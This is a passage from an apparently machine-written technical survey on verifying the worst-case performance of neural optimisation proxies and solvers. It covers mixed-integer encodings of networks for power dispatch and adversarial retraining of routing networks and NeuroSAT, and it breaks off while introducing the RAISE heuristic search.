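A = d − 0.8z, where z = max(d − 78, 0),

and leaves the remainder to B. The maximum in this formula is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of neural networks, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

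A mixed-integer linear program may contain only linear constraints, but it can require some variables to be whole numbers. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a variable b that must be 0 or 1 can record which side applies. Let s be the unit's input, here d − 78, which lies between −18 and 22. Four constraints then describe the unit:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ s

z ≤ 22b

z ≤ s + 18(1 − b)

At a demand of 88 MW, s is 10. With b = 1, z must be at least 10 and at most 10, so it is 10. With b = 0, z would have to be at least 10 and at most 0, which is impossible. At 68 MW, s is −10. With b = 1, z would have to be at least 0 and at most −10, which is impossible. With b = 0, z must be 0. The constraints therefore allow only the values that the real unit outputs. Constraints like these for every unit, together with the linear equations between layers, describe the whole network.

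Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. They first let b take fractional values, which makes the program easy to solve but allows outputs that the network cannot produce. At 88 MW, for example, b = 0.7 allows any z from 10 to 15.4. The result is only an upper limit on the worst case, so the solver splits the problem into b = 0 and b = 1 and repeats the calculation for each. It drops a branch when its upper limit is no worse than an instance the solver has already found. Narrower ranges for s allow fewer impossible outputs, and a unit whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no b. The n remaining units can still have up to 2ⁿ combinations of b values.

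### The largest violation

To find how far the proxy can exceed A's limit, we maximise A − 80 subject to these constraints. If b = 0, demand is at most 78 MW and A equals demand, so A stays within its limit. If b = 1, A is 0.2d + 62.4, which reaches 82.4 MW at d = 100. These two cases cover every demand, so the largest violation is exactly 2.4 MW.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) introduced the first framework of this kind for dispatch proxies. They tested it on seven grids with 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, loads and generators connect. Each neural network had three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and they set 80% of the weights to zero during training to simplify the program. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They compared the computed worst case with the worst result among all 100,000 training and test samples.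 The table gives violations in megawatts for four of the grids, averaged over five trained networks.

| Grid | Generator limit, sampled | Generator limit, computed | Line limit, sampled | Line limit, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

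Venzke and colleagues say the computed values are up to ten times larger than the sampled ones, though the line violation on the 118-bus grid is 33 times larger. The generator violation on the same grid, 997.8 MW, is almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. On the 57-bus grid, the method proved that no permitted demand would overload a line. On a laptop, the method took an average of 3.4 minutes to narrow the ranges and 1.4 minutes to solve the programs for both kinds of violation.

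The worst demands were at the edge of the permitted region. When the researchers checked the same networks only for loads between 68% and 92%, every worst case on the three grids they examined fell below a fifth of its original value. They therefore recommend training a proxy on a wider range of demands than it will be used on. In the two-generator example, limiting demand to 88 MW eliminates the violation.

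This probably also explains why sampling missed so much. When 99 loads vary independently, high and low values largely cancel, so a random sample almost never has most loads near their extremes. But random sampling is a weak baseline, and a guided search would probably have come closer to the computed values.

The proofs are weaker because they rely partly on sampling. To reduce the number of binary variables, Venzke and colleagues fixed every unit that was always on or always off across the 100,000 samples, which was more than half of the units. A unit could still switch at an unsampled demand, and the program would then exclude that demand or model the network incorrectly there. Fixing a unit is safe only if its computed range rules out switching.

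### Why the optimality gap is harder

Suppose the proxy in the example also caps A at 80 MW, so every dispatch is feasible and the only possible failure is excess cost. The worst demand is 80 MW. The proxy uses 78.4 MW from A and 1.6 MW from B, which costs $832 an hour, 4% more than the optimum of $800. The gap shrinks to zero at 78 and 88 MW, so this worst case is in the middle of the range, and cutting off the edges would not remove it.

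A violation is measured by comparing the proxy's output with a fixed limit, whereas the gap depends on the optimal cost, which changes with demand and must itself be found by minimisation. Finding the worst-case gap therefore means solving one optimisation problem with another inside it, and standard solvers cannot handle that form.

Venzke and colleagues replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions. A dispatch in a linear program is optimal exactly when one can assign a price to every limit so that certain conditions hold. One condition is that each limit is either reached or has a price of zero. In the example, A's limit has a price of $20 when demand is above 80 MW, because one more megawatt from A would replace one from B, and a price of zero when demand is lower. Each limit therefore needs another binary variable to represent which of the two cases holds. Solving the programs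 for the gap, and for the distance between the predicted and the optimal dispatch, took 25.6 minutes on the 118-bus grid. These programs did not finish within three hours on the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, although the programs for violations did. The extra cost was modest where the computation finished. On the 118-bus grid it was at most 1.6% of the cost of running the grid at full load, compared with 0.2% in the samples.

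### Compact optimality verification

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, found that the optimality conditions are unnecessary. Their program is

maximise cost(proxy's dispatch for d) − cost(y),

over all permitted demands d and all feasible dispatches y. Nothing requires y to be optimal. But a cheaper y makes the difference larger, so at the maximum y must be the cheapest feasible dispatch. At 80 MW in the example, y could be 70 MW from A and 10 MW from B, which costs $1,000 and gives a difference of −$168. The optimal y gives +$32, and no feasible y gives more.

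This works only because the optimal cost is subtracted. It would fail for the distance between the predicted and the optimal dispatch, because maximising would then select a distant, expensive y instead of the optimal one. The method also works for percentage gaps. For example, the gap exceeds 5% on some instance if the maximum of the proxy's cost minus 1.05 times cost(y) is positive.

Chen and colleagues tested proxies whose last layers adjust the dispatch until it meets demand and respects the generators' limits. The dispatch can still overload lines, but this adds a penalty to the cost. All loads could rise or fall together by up to a chosen percentage, and each could also vary by 5% on its own. On the 300-bus grid, the compact program had 325 binary variables, compared with 861 for the older formulation. With a common variation of up to 2%, the compact program took 7 minutes to solve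 and the older one took 22. With up to 5%, they took 2.9 and 4.9 hours. Neither formulation finished within six hours for larger variations, or for any variation on a grid with 1,354 buses.

The compact program also works for problems with yes-or-no decisions, for which the older optimality conditions do not exist. Chen and colleagues used it on a knapsack proxy that scores the items and packs them in order of score. They computed the exact worst case for 80 items in 100 minutes when values and capacity could vary by up to 5%, but six hours were not enough when they could vary by up to 10%. Part of the difficulty is sorting, which requires a binary variable for every pairing of an item with a position, or 6,400 for 80 items.

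The same study shows that a guided search can fall far short of the maximum. Chen and colleagues ran a white-box search for large gaps, using 50,000 solved cases to approximate the optimal cost. On the 300-bus grid with 1% variation, it found a demand with an excess cost of $562,348 in 7 seconds. The exact program needed 166 seconds to prove that the maximum was $564,263. On the 118-bus grid with 20% variation, the search found only $6,049, while the maximum was $69,109. The search results alone could not show which of the two was close to the maximum.

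An exact run that stops before finishing still gives lower and upper bounds on the worst case, but they can be far apart. On the 1,354-bus grid with 20% variation, the largest excess cost lies between $0.58 million and $236 million.

### Training for better guarantees

Full alternating-current power flow is harder still, because voltages and currents are multiplied together and the program is no longer linear. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses upper bounds on the worst case during training, which take far less computation than exact answers.

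Their method, bound propagation, encloses each unit between straight lines and carries these lines through the network. In the two-generator example, the line above the ReLU is 0.55(d − 60). Using it instead of the true unit gives an upper limit of $176 an hour on the excess cost, while the true worst case is $32. The limit is loose, but it is a simple formula in the network's weights, so training can reduce it along with the ordinary error. After training, Giraud and colleagues computed tighter limits with α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It can only check whether a violation can exceed a given size, so they ran it with different sizes to narrow down the worst case.

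They tested grids with 57 to 793 buses. One type of network predicts the voltage at every bus, from which one can calculate all the other quantities. It had three hidden layers, with 100 units each for the smallest grid and 250 for the largest. The table shows the results for the largest grid. Violations are in per-unit values, the standard scaled units of power engineering, in which a normal voltage is about 1.

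| 793-bus grid | Ordinary training | Training with worst-case limits |
|---|---|---|
| Worst generator violation in 5,000 test cases | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Proved limit on generator violation | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Proved limit on line violation | 38.33 | 2.12 |
| Proved limit on voltage violation | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Training time, hours | 19.9 | 28.3 |

The two networks look the same on the generator test, yet their proved limits differ by a factor of about 800. Much of that difference must come from loose limits. On the usual scale of 100 MW per unit, 3,820 units would be about 29 times the grid's entire load, which is not a realistic forecast of the network's behaviour. Giraud and colleagues also stopped each computation after 300 seconds. The new training clearly makes a network easier to verify, but the figures do not show how much it improves the true worst case.

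The remaining limits are too high for many uses. A voltage violation of 0.35 is about a third of normal voltage, and Giraud and colleagues accept that it may have to fall before wide deployment. They are less worried about generator settings, which an operator can cap. The new training did make it possible to prove that no line limit can be violated on the 57-bus grid.

### Certifying each answer

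Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, object to using worst-case results to decide whether a proxy is fit for use, because the results take a lot of computation and, in their view, are too pessimistic. Proxies with average gaps below 1% can have worst-case gaps above 100%, so a worst-case test would reject proxies that do well on almost every instance. The paper instead proposes checking each answer as the proxy produces it.

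The check relies on duality, which gives lower limits on the optimal cost. In the example, choose a price p for electricity of at most $30, and a rent r for A's capacity that is at least zero and at least p − 10. Then every feasible dispatch satisfies

10A + 30B ≥ (p − r)A + pB = pd − rA ≥ pd − 80r.

So pd − 80r can never exceed the optimal cost for any choice of p and r, though a poor choice makes this lower bound less useful.

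Klamkin and colleagues train a second network to predict these prices. Suppose demand is 84 MW. The proxy's dispatch costs $936, and the second network predicts p = 29 and r = 19, which proves that the optimum is at least $916. The gap is therefore at most 20/916, or 2.2%. If the user accepts gaps of up to 3%, the proxy's dispatch is used. If the tolerance is 2%, a conventional solver takes over, even though the true optimum is $920 and the gap is only 1.7%. Errors in the second network can cause unnecessary solver runs like this one, but they can't cause a dispatch outside the tolerance to be accepted.

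The tests used three grids, and each of the two networks had four hidden layers of 256 units. The table compares the hybrid method with a conventional solver running on 24 processors, for a batch of 240,000 instances. The speedups come from networks trained for a tolerance of 1%.

| Grid | Parameters, both networks | Training time | Conventional solver | Speedup at 1% tolerance | Speedup at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
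| 1,354 buses | 1.3 million | 28 min | 91 s | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 buses | 2.5 million | 32 min | 200 s | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 buses | 7.4 million | 70 min | 711 s | 925 | 1,113 |

Even the speedup of 388 is possible only if the conventional solver handles less than about 0.3% of the instances. This supports the claim that bad answers are rare, at least for the distribution of demands tested. With a stricter tolerance of 0.5%, the speedup on the smallest grid falls to 1.9. The speedups also exclude training time, which on the largest grid is about as long as solving six batches conventionally, so the method saves time only for users who solve many batches.

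Klamkin and colleagues are right that a worst case gives no information about how common failures are. Their method avoids bad answers on hard instances by taking longer, so a batch full of hard instances would take about as long as it does without the proxy. The method suits overnight planning studies well but is less suitable for an operator who needs every answer within a second. It also depends on tight lower limits, which duality provides for convex problems such as this one. For tours, linear programming gives a lower limit only through a relaxation, and the best tour may be longer than that limit, so an optimal tour could fail the check.

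### MetaOpt and hand-written heuristics

MetaOpt, a system that Namyar and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies the same approach when the inner solver is a hand-written heuristic rather than a neural network. The user describes the heuristic and the optimum as constraints or optimisation problems, and MetaOpt combines them into a single program for a standard solver.

Demand pinning, the Microsoft routing rule mentioned earlier, sends every small demand along its shortest path and then routes the large ones optimally with the remaining capacity. Suppose the links from node 1 to node 2 and from node 2 to node 3 can each carry 100 units, and a detour from 1 to 3 through 4 and 5 can carry 50. The demands are 100 from 1 to 2, 100 from 2 to 3, and 50 from 1 to 3. The rule pins the small demand to the path through 2, where it takes half the capacity of both links. Only 50 units of each large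 demand still fit, so the total is 150. If the small demand took the detour instead, the network could carry all 250.

The 33.9% gap came from Cogentco, a network with 197 nodes. The bad cases followed the same pattern, with many demands between distant nodes falling just below the pinning threshold. Namyar and colleagues changed the rule so that it pins a demand only if its shortest path is short. With one choice of settings, this change reduced the largest gap MetaOpt could find by a factor of 12.5.

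When the program tests a heuristic, the difficult half can be the heuristic itself. The optimum needs no special treatment, because routing maximises traffic, so maximising the optimum minus the heuristic's result already selects the best routing. Chen and colleagues describe their equivalence as new, but MetaOpt used this idea in 2023. The pinning rule also optimises the routes of the large demands. Without further conditions, the program would choose bad routes for them to increase the difference, so MetaOpt has to add optimality conditions for the heuristic.

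On large networks, MetaOpt allows each demand only a few values, divides the network into clusters and limits the solving time for each part, so it can miss the true worst case. It still found differences 1.7 to 17 times larger than the best found by random search, hill climbing or simulated annealing. These are simple methods, and the comparison did not include stronger black-box optimisers such as CMA-ES.

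On small problems, MetaOpt can give complete proofs. The first-fit decreasing rule packs items from largest to smallest, putting each into the first bin with room. MetaOpt proved that when six bins are enough, this rule never needs more than eight, and found an example where it needs eight. For items with two dimensions, such as memory and processor time, Namyar and colleagues used a pattern in MetaOpt's examples to prove that one version of the rule can need at least twice the optimal number of bins, for every optimal number above one.

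### Size and the need for a model

All the whole-region methods become impractical as networks, problems or permitted regions grow. One response is to use smaller networks. Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, trained a proxy with two layers of 50 units for a 118-bus grid. Its average gap was 0.05%, compared with 0.55% for a network with two layers of 472 units and the same type of loss. They argue that the smaller size makes verification feasible, but they did not run a verifier.

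Verification tools are also improving. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first. The tool still uses mixed-integer programs for some smaller networks. *E-Globe* (2026) addresses the many cases that bound propagation leaves undecided by narrowing the range of possible worst cases from both sides until it is small enough. However, general verifiers do not always accept the extra constraints that describe a feasible dispatch, so Chen and colleagues had to use a mixed-integer solver.

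Rounding also restricts what a proof can show, because proofs usually treat arithmetic as exact, while a computer running the network rounds every step. Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing a small tolerance on the limits can make a property both provable and refutable, so the 2026 rules required the inputs of counterexamples to satisfy the original limits exactly. Rounding hardly matters for a gap of several percent, but it could matter for a proof that a violation is exactly zero.

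Computing the worst case exactly requires a mathematical model of the optimiser, which rules out many learned optimisers. Even for a simple packing rule, someone has to introduce a variable for each item and bin that records whether that bin is the first with room for the item. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (2024) compares writing such models to programming in assembly language, because it takes expertise and is easy to get wrong. An automated search for LLM-written heuristics keeps producing new programs, each of which would need its own model, so some work on these searches uses statistical certificates instead.

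Networks that build tours raise a different problem. The network of Kool and colleagues multiplies vectors together and applies exponentials, neither of which is piecewise linear, and it runs its decoder again for every city. An exact program would have to describe all these steps and the set of valid tours. Chen and colleagues leave to future work both transformers and networks that build their answers step by step.

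## Retraining neural solvers on hard instances

If a network fails on some kind of instance because its training data included too few examples, training it on more of them should help. Researchers have tried this with routing networks, NeuroSAT and solvers for several objectives. Retraining often removes most failures on instances similar to those added, but it helps much less reliably on other hard instances and can make the network worse on ordinary ones.

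### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its average loss on random instances. Adversarial training includes instances chosen because the current network fails on them. In its basic form, it replaces each random instance x with the worst one in a set N(x) of permitted variations:

minimise over θ: average over x of [ max over x′ in N(x) of loss(θ, x′) ].

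Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, describe retraining on hard instances as two loops. The inner loop keeps the solver's weights fixed and changes the instances to increase the loss, usually with a few gradient steps. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed instances. The inner loop runs again after that, because the new weights may have new weaknesses.

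Gradient steps rarely reach the true maximum, so the network trains on the worst cases they find rather than the worst that exist. Each step also takes a lot of computation, because it requires running the network and calculating gradients. Zhou and colleagues therefore start from a network that has already learned to solve ordinary instances, and they use a single gradient step per attack in their main experiments. Other researchers prepare the hard instances once, before retraining begins.

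NeuroSAT learns from formulas labelled as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, so it can train on a modified formula only if the correct label is known. Most routing networks learn from the lengths of the tours they produce, so they can train on maps whose optimal tour is unknown.

### The hardness-adaptive curriculum

Zhang and colleagues built a full version of this procedure for 50-city tours, using the network of Kool and colleagues. They first measured how a network trained on uniform maps performed on clustered ones. Their generator places three to seven cluster centres in a square of side c, scatters cities around each centre, and rescales the map to the unit square. The network's average gap was 3.5% with c = 10 and 20.0% with c = 100. They used these maps only for testing and created the hard training maps another way.

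Their hardness score, mentioned earlier, compares the current network M with M′, a copy that has had a few extra training steps:

H(X, M) = (C(M, X) − C(M′, X)) / C(M′, X).

C is the average length of the tours a network samples on map X. Suppose network M's tours average 6.0, its copy's tours average 5.7, and the shortest tour is 5.6. The hardness is then (6.0 − 5.7)/5.7, or 5.3%, while the true gap is (6.0 − 5.6)/5.6, or 7.1%. A map's hardness changes as the network learns.

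To make a hard map, the generator starts with a uniform one and repeatedly applies

X ← φ(X + η∇H(X, M)),

where η is the step size and φ stretches the map to fill the unit square. The gradient of H is an average over sampled tours π:

∇H = average of [ (C(π)/C′) ∇log p(π) + ∇C(π)/C′ ].

Here C(π) is the length of the tour π, p(π) is the probability that the network produces it, and C′ is the average length of the copy's tours. The first term moves the cities to make the network more likely to produce its longer tours. The second moves them to lengthen the sampled tours. Zhang and colleagues treat C′ as a constant, although moving the cities changes the copy's tours too. The second term can therefore spread the cities out, which lengthens every tour without making the map harder, though the rescaling undoes some of this.

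The update is based on Langevin dynamics, a random sampling method that adds noise at every step. It leaves out the noise, so it climbs towards a nearby hard map and depends on the random starting maps for variety.

Larger steps gave harder maps. The network's average gap was 1.7% on uniform maps, compared with 2.9% on maps generated with η = 1, 12.4% with η = 5 and 14.7% with η = 10. The largest gap was nearly nine times the uniform one, somewhat less than the tenfold increase that Zhang and colleagues claim. They do not explain why the gap was only 0.7% with η = 0.1, which would make those maps easier than uniform ones.

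Each training batch mixes uniform and hard maps, and map i gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(F(Hᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(F(Hⱼ)/T).

F is a fixed transformation of the hardness, and the temperature T controls how strongly hardness affects a map's weight. If two maps have F(H) equal to 0.02 and 0.12, their weights are almost equal at T = 20, but at T = 0.05 the harder map gets 88% of the total. The temperature should therefore fall during training, so that the network trains on all maps about equally at first and gradually concentrates on the hard ones. The paper's pseudocode raises the temperature instead, which contradicts the explanation in its text. Zhou and colleagues lowered the temperature from 20 when they reimplemented the method.

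Training on the generated maps clearly reduced the gap on clustered maps, which the network had not seen in training. The weighting made training faster and its results less variable. However, Zhang and colleagues compared their generator only with training on uniform maps. A random mixture of layouts might have worked as well, so the experiment does not show that the maps have to be hard for the current network. They also did not report how the retrained network performed on uniform maps.

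### Retraining on two-row maps

Li and Zhang prepared their hard instances in advance. They replaced a quarter of the uniform training maps with variations on the two-row layout, where most cities are not next to their nearest neighbours on the best tour. They then trained six existing networks further. For TSP-Transformer, this meant 12.8 million more maps, less than 1% of the number in its original training. The table shows the average gaps, in percent, before and after this further training, when the networks built one tour per map by greedy decoding.

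| Network | Two-row | Scale-free | Shifted | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP-GNN | 40.945 → 31.020 | 14.238 → 12.687 | 19.189 → 17.627 | 4.227 → 4.157 |
| TSP-Transformer | 29.838 → 0.637 | 2.968 → 2.095 | 30.730 → 4.280 | 0.248 → 0.192 |
| POMO | 9.992 → 2.037 | 6.143 → 6.506 | 3.460 → 3.445 | 0.365 → 0.385 |
| Pointerformer | 30.933 → 1.166 | 7.212 → 7.031 | 24.722 → 21.547 | 0.371 → 0.347 |
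| CycleFormer | 70.228 → 1.965 | 13.008 → 10.744 | 72.752 → 66.753 | 0.593 → 0.563 |
| CycleFormer, large | 93.356 → 0.643 | 9.592 → 9.048 | 60.573 → 32.806 | 0.207 → 0.154 |

Retraining cut TSP-Transformer's gap on two-row maps by 98% and left every network except TSP-GNN with a gap near or below 2%. These networks could therefore solve such maps well, but their original training had not prepared them for it.

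The improvement carried over poorly to scale-free maps, which also have a low nearest-neighbour density but were not used in retraining. TSP-Transformer's gap shrank by only 29% there. POMO got slightly worse, and it also got worse with beam search. If retraining had corrected a general tendency to go to the nearest city, performance on scale-free maps should have improved much more. The networks seem to have learned mainly how to handle the two-row layout.

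For four of the six networks, results improved proportionally more on shifted maps, whose density is close to that of uniform maps, than on scale-free maps. One possible reason is that retraining taught some networks to cope with cities that are close together, since the shortest tours average 1.97 on two-row maps and 1.92 on shifted maps, compared with 4.71 on scale-free maps. The pattern is only suggestive, because two large improvements, for TSP-Transformer and the large CycleFormer, account for most of it.

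Five networks also improved slightly on uniform maps. Li and Zhang did not train a comparison group on uniform maps alone for the same length of time, so the extra training may explain the improvement.

### Retraining NeuroSAT

Geisler and colleagues did include a comparison group. They trained NeuroSAT for 60 epochs on 50,000 formulas, then for 10 more epochs in which they perturbed 5% of the formulas with their attacks. The attacks on satisfiable formulas could change only 1% of the literals, because changing 5% of them harmed the network's performance. They trained the comparison networks without attacks but on 10% more formulas. The table shows accuracy in percent.

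| Test formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more formulas | Adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| SATLIB benchmark | 66.1 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| UNI3SAT benchmark | 86.0 | 85.1 | 86.9 |

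The gains are small but extend to formulas much larger than those in training. The extra formulas brought almost no gain, which suggests that the attacks helped. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the retrained networks ran for 17% more epochs. The drop on SATLIB may be noise, since accuracy there varied by about 3 points between ordinary training runs.

Accuracy of 54% under attack is still very poor. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, so always answering "unsatisfiable" would score 50%. Geisler and colleagues suspect that the network is not expressive enough, meaning no setting of its weights would solve the changed formulas well.

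### A fixed pool of hard instances

Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for solvers with several objectives. Before retraining, they attack the original network under 101 weightings of the objectives when there are two, or 105 when there are three. Each weighting yields 100 hard instances. This pool of about 10,000 instances stays fixed during retraining, although some may soon stop being hard for the network.

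The search during retraining is over preferences instead. For each batch, the program picks a set of weights, creates several slightly different sets, and runs the network with each. It then trains on the set with the highest value of

max over k of λₖ × |fₖ − zₖ|,

where λₖ is the weight of objective k, fₖ the solution's result on it and zₖ an ideal result. This value can be high because the network did badly, or because the preference gives a large weight to an objective that no solution can satisfy well. The rule is therefore only a rough guide to the network's weaknesses, much as a tour's length is a poor guide to its gap.

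Each of the 200 epochs combined the pool with 10,000 new uniform instances. On clustered 100-city maps with two objectives, retraining cut the hypervolume gap of the solver PMOCO from 1.40% to 0.06%, and that of EMNH from 1.19% to 0.57%. With three objectives, PMOCO's gap fell from 3.07% to 0.96%. On uniform maps larger than those in training, its gap fell from 1.69% to 0.81% with 150 cities, but only from 2.29% to 2.17% with 200.

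These results are good evidence that the retrained solvers handle clustered maps better. But Liu and colleagues did not attack the solvers again after retraining, so it is unknown whether the defence works against the attack that supplied the hard instances. They also report no comparison with 200 more epochs of uniform training.

### Does robustness cost ordinary performance?

In image classification, training against attacks often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Geisler and colleagues argue that combinatorial problems need not have this trade-off, because a perfect solver is right with or without an attack. They prove that if the chosen family of networks contains such a solver, minimising the loss under attack also minimises the ordinary loss.

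The proof requires every changed instance to have the correct label, because training on wrong labels would penalise correct answers. Sound perturbations meet this condition. The proof also requires the family to contain a perfect network, which is harder to satisfy. A polynomial-time network that was perfect at every size would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, so this condition probably fails for large instances.

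Zhou and colleagues attacked POMO with a variant of Zhang and colleagues' gradient method, which can move every city. On 100-city tours, adversarial training reduced the average gap on attacked maps from 35.8% to 0.39%, but raised the gap on uniform maps from 0.144% to 0.365%. With 200 cities, the gap on uniform maps rose from 0.74% to 2.15%.

Both findings can be right, because the proof is about the best possible network and the measurement is about one network after limited training. Of POMO's two sets of weights, one is better on uniform maps and the other on attacked maps, and neither is perfect. Correct labels can't explain the difference, because POMO's reward is based on the true length of its tour on the changed map, so the attack never causes a good tour to be penalised.

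Zhou and colleagues mainly blame POMO's limited capacity, but their own test of a larger network gives little support for this explanation. After adversarial training, a POMO with 3.64 million parameters had a slightly smaller gap than the network with about 1 million on uniform maps (0.335% versus 0.365%), but a slightly larger one on attacked maps (0.406% versus 0.390%). Three small networks, retrained separately, had gaps of 0.255% on uniform maps and 0.295% on attacked ones when the best of their three tours was counted.

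The choice of training maps probably matters too. In basic adversarial training, POMO was trained only on attacked maps, so it could gradually get worse on uniform ones. Zhou and colleagues also retrained three networks with Zhang and colleagues' curriculum, which keeps uniform maps in the mixture. Those networks had a gap of 0.135% on uniform maps and 0.344% on attacked ones. They did much better on uniform maps and slightly worse on attacked ones than three networks trained only on attacked maps. Geisler and colleagues perturbed only 5% of NeuroSAT's training formulas, which may be one reason its ordinary accuracy did not fall.

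Training on a broader mixture of instances can also be combined with extra model capacity without any attack. *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) reports that delivery-routing networks overfit to one degree of constraint tightness, such as how little each vehicle can carry. The remedy is to train on degrees of tightness drawn evenly from the whole range and to add a module of several expert sub-networks. The paper leaves choosing the degrees according to where the network does badly for future work.

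### Three cooperating networks

To reduce the trade-off, Zhou and colleagues train several networks together, a method they call the Collaborative Neural Framework. Most of their experiments use three copies of POMO. A much smaller network, the router, assigns training maps to the copies.

1. Draw 64 uniform maps. Attack each map once against every copy, which gives 192 "local" hard maps.
2. Make 64 "global" hard maps by attacking whichever copy currently does best on each map. If the attack has several steps, choose the best copy again before each one.
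3. Run all three copies on the 320 maps. The router receives the maps and the tour lengths, and gives every pairing of a map and a copy a score.
4. Train each copy on the 64 maps with its highest scores. A map can go to several copies or to none, but every copy gets the same number of maps.
5. Run the copies again. Reward the router according to how much the shortest of the three tours has improved on the chosen maps.

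The router is used only in training. To solve a new map, the user runs all three copies and keeps the shortest tour. One copy can therefore specialise in uniform maps while the others handle attacked ones, and the three together still do well on both. After training, not every copy was good at both kinds.

The global attack is meant to find maps on which the whole team fails, since damaging one copy achieves little if another still finds a good tour. But the main experiments used only one attack step, so the target could not change partway through. A global hard map then differs from the best copy's own local one only through random choices, such as the step size. The ablation study used two steps, and there the router made more difference than the global attack.

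The table gives the average gap, in percent, on 1,000 maps of each kind. The attacked maps are the same for every method and come from attacks on the original POMO.

| Method | Networks | Uniform, 100 cities | Attacked, 100 cities | Uniform, 200 cities | Attacked, 200 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original POMO | 1 | 0.144 | 35.803 | 0.736 | 63.477 |
| Basic adversarial training | 1 | 0.365 | 0.390 | 2.151 | 1.248 |
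| Basic adversarial training | 3 | 0.255 | 0.295 | 1.884 | 1.090 |
| Curriculum of Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 0.135 | 0.344 | 0.683 | 1.308 |
| Cooperating networks | 3 | 0.118 | 0.236 | 0.614 | 0.954 |

The cooperating networks have the smallest gap in every column, including on uniform maps. The study didn't test a team of three networks with ordinary training, so some of their advantage over the original POMO on uniform maps may come from having three attempts at each map. The comparison with the other teams is fairer. Training the cooperating networks took 85 hours, compared with 32 for the basic method with three networks, but giving the basic method about as much time reduced its gaps only to 0.246% and 0.278%.

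New attacks on the retrained team produced an average gap of 0.217%, no worse than the gap on the old attacked maps. This could mean that few bad maps remain, or that an attack with one gradient step is too weak to find them. A longer search against the team would help show which.

Li and Zhang prove that, unless P = NP, no collection of efficient solvers whose number grows only polynomially with instance size can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem exactly. If one could, running all its solvers and keeping the best answer would be an efficient exact algorithm. They conclude that a universal neural solver is infeasible even for small instances, but the theorem concerns growth with size, so it does not apply to 50-city maps. Their version for approximate answers applies only where no efficient algorithm can guarantee the desired gap from the optimum. Theorists have known since the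 1990s that efficient algorithms can guarantee any fixed gap above zero for cities on a plane, so the theorem does not rule out a collection of solvers that stays within 1% of the optimum on every such map.

### Performance on other maps

Zhou and colleagues also tested the 100-city networks on maps that neither their uniform generator nor their attack had produced. In rotated maps, some cities are turned around the origin, and in exploded maps, cities near a random point are moved outwards, leaving a hole. Basic adversarial training made a single POMO worse on both, raising its gap from 0.471% to 0.640% on rotated maps and from 0.238% to 0.364% on exploded ones. The cooperating networks reduced the gaps to 0.193% and 0.084%. The curriculum of Zhang and colleagues did nearly as well with three networks, at 0.204% and 0.107%, so most of this benefit does not depend on the router.

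Results on benchmark library instances are less even. The table shows gaps in percent for four of them.

| Instance | Original POMO | Basic adversarial training | Curriculum | Cooperating networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bier127 | 12.48 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| pr107 | 0.85 | 7.94 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| pr226 | 3.86 | 11.31 | 6.34 | 5.66 |
| pr264 | 12.26 | 22.91 | 9.69 | 9.42 |

All three kinds of retraining nearly eliminated the failure on bier127. But basic adversarial training created a serious failure on pr107, which the original network solved well, and made two existing failures much worse. The cooperating networks avoided most of this damage, although they were still worse than the original on pr226. Anyone who retrains a network therefore has to search for failures again, including on instances it used to solve well.

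For some users, improving the tours with local search may be a better remedy than retraining. DeepACO, a method that combines a network with repeated sampling of tours, had a gap of 9.71% on the attacked 100-city maps after 100 rounds. Adding local search reduced the gap to 0.00%. The attacks had targeted POMO, however, so DeepACO may still have weaknesses of its own. DeepACO also took 5.6 hours to solve the 1,000 maps, while the three cooperating networks took about 20 seconds.

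## Searching for bad instances while a language model writes heuristics

Unlike a neural network, a heuristic written by a language model has no weights to retrain. When such a heuristic fails, researchers can change the search that produces the code. They can add instances on which the current code does badly, or change how they score the code.

### Evolving code by its average score

A language model searching for heuristics repeatedly rewrites the programs that score best on a set of sample instances. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) describes how FunSearch evolves several separate groups of programs, regularly deletes the worse half of the groups, and starts new ones from the best surviving programs. The score is usually an average over samples from one distribution. This encourages narrow solutions, because a trick that works only on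 that distribution scores as well as one that works everywhere, and many small gains can outweigh a rare large loss. For example, a program that saves 3% on nine instances and wastes 20% on a tenth is still 0.7% ahead on average.

### How RAISE attacks its own heuristics

RAISE, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2026, adds a search for bad instances to this loop. Its stated aim is to find the heuristic h with the best worst-case score,

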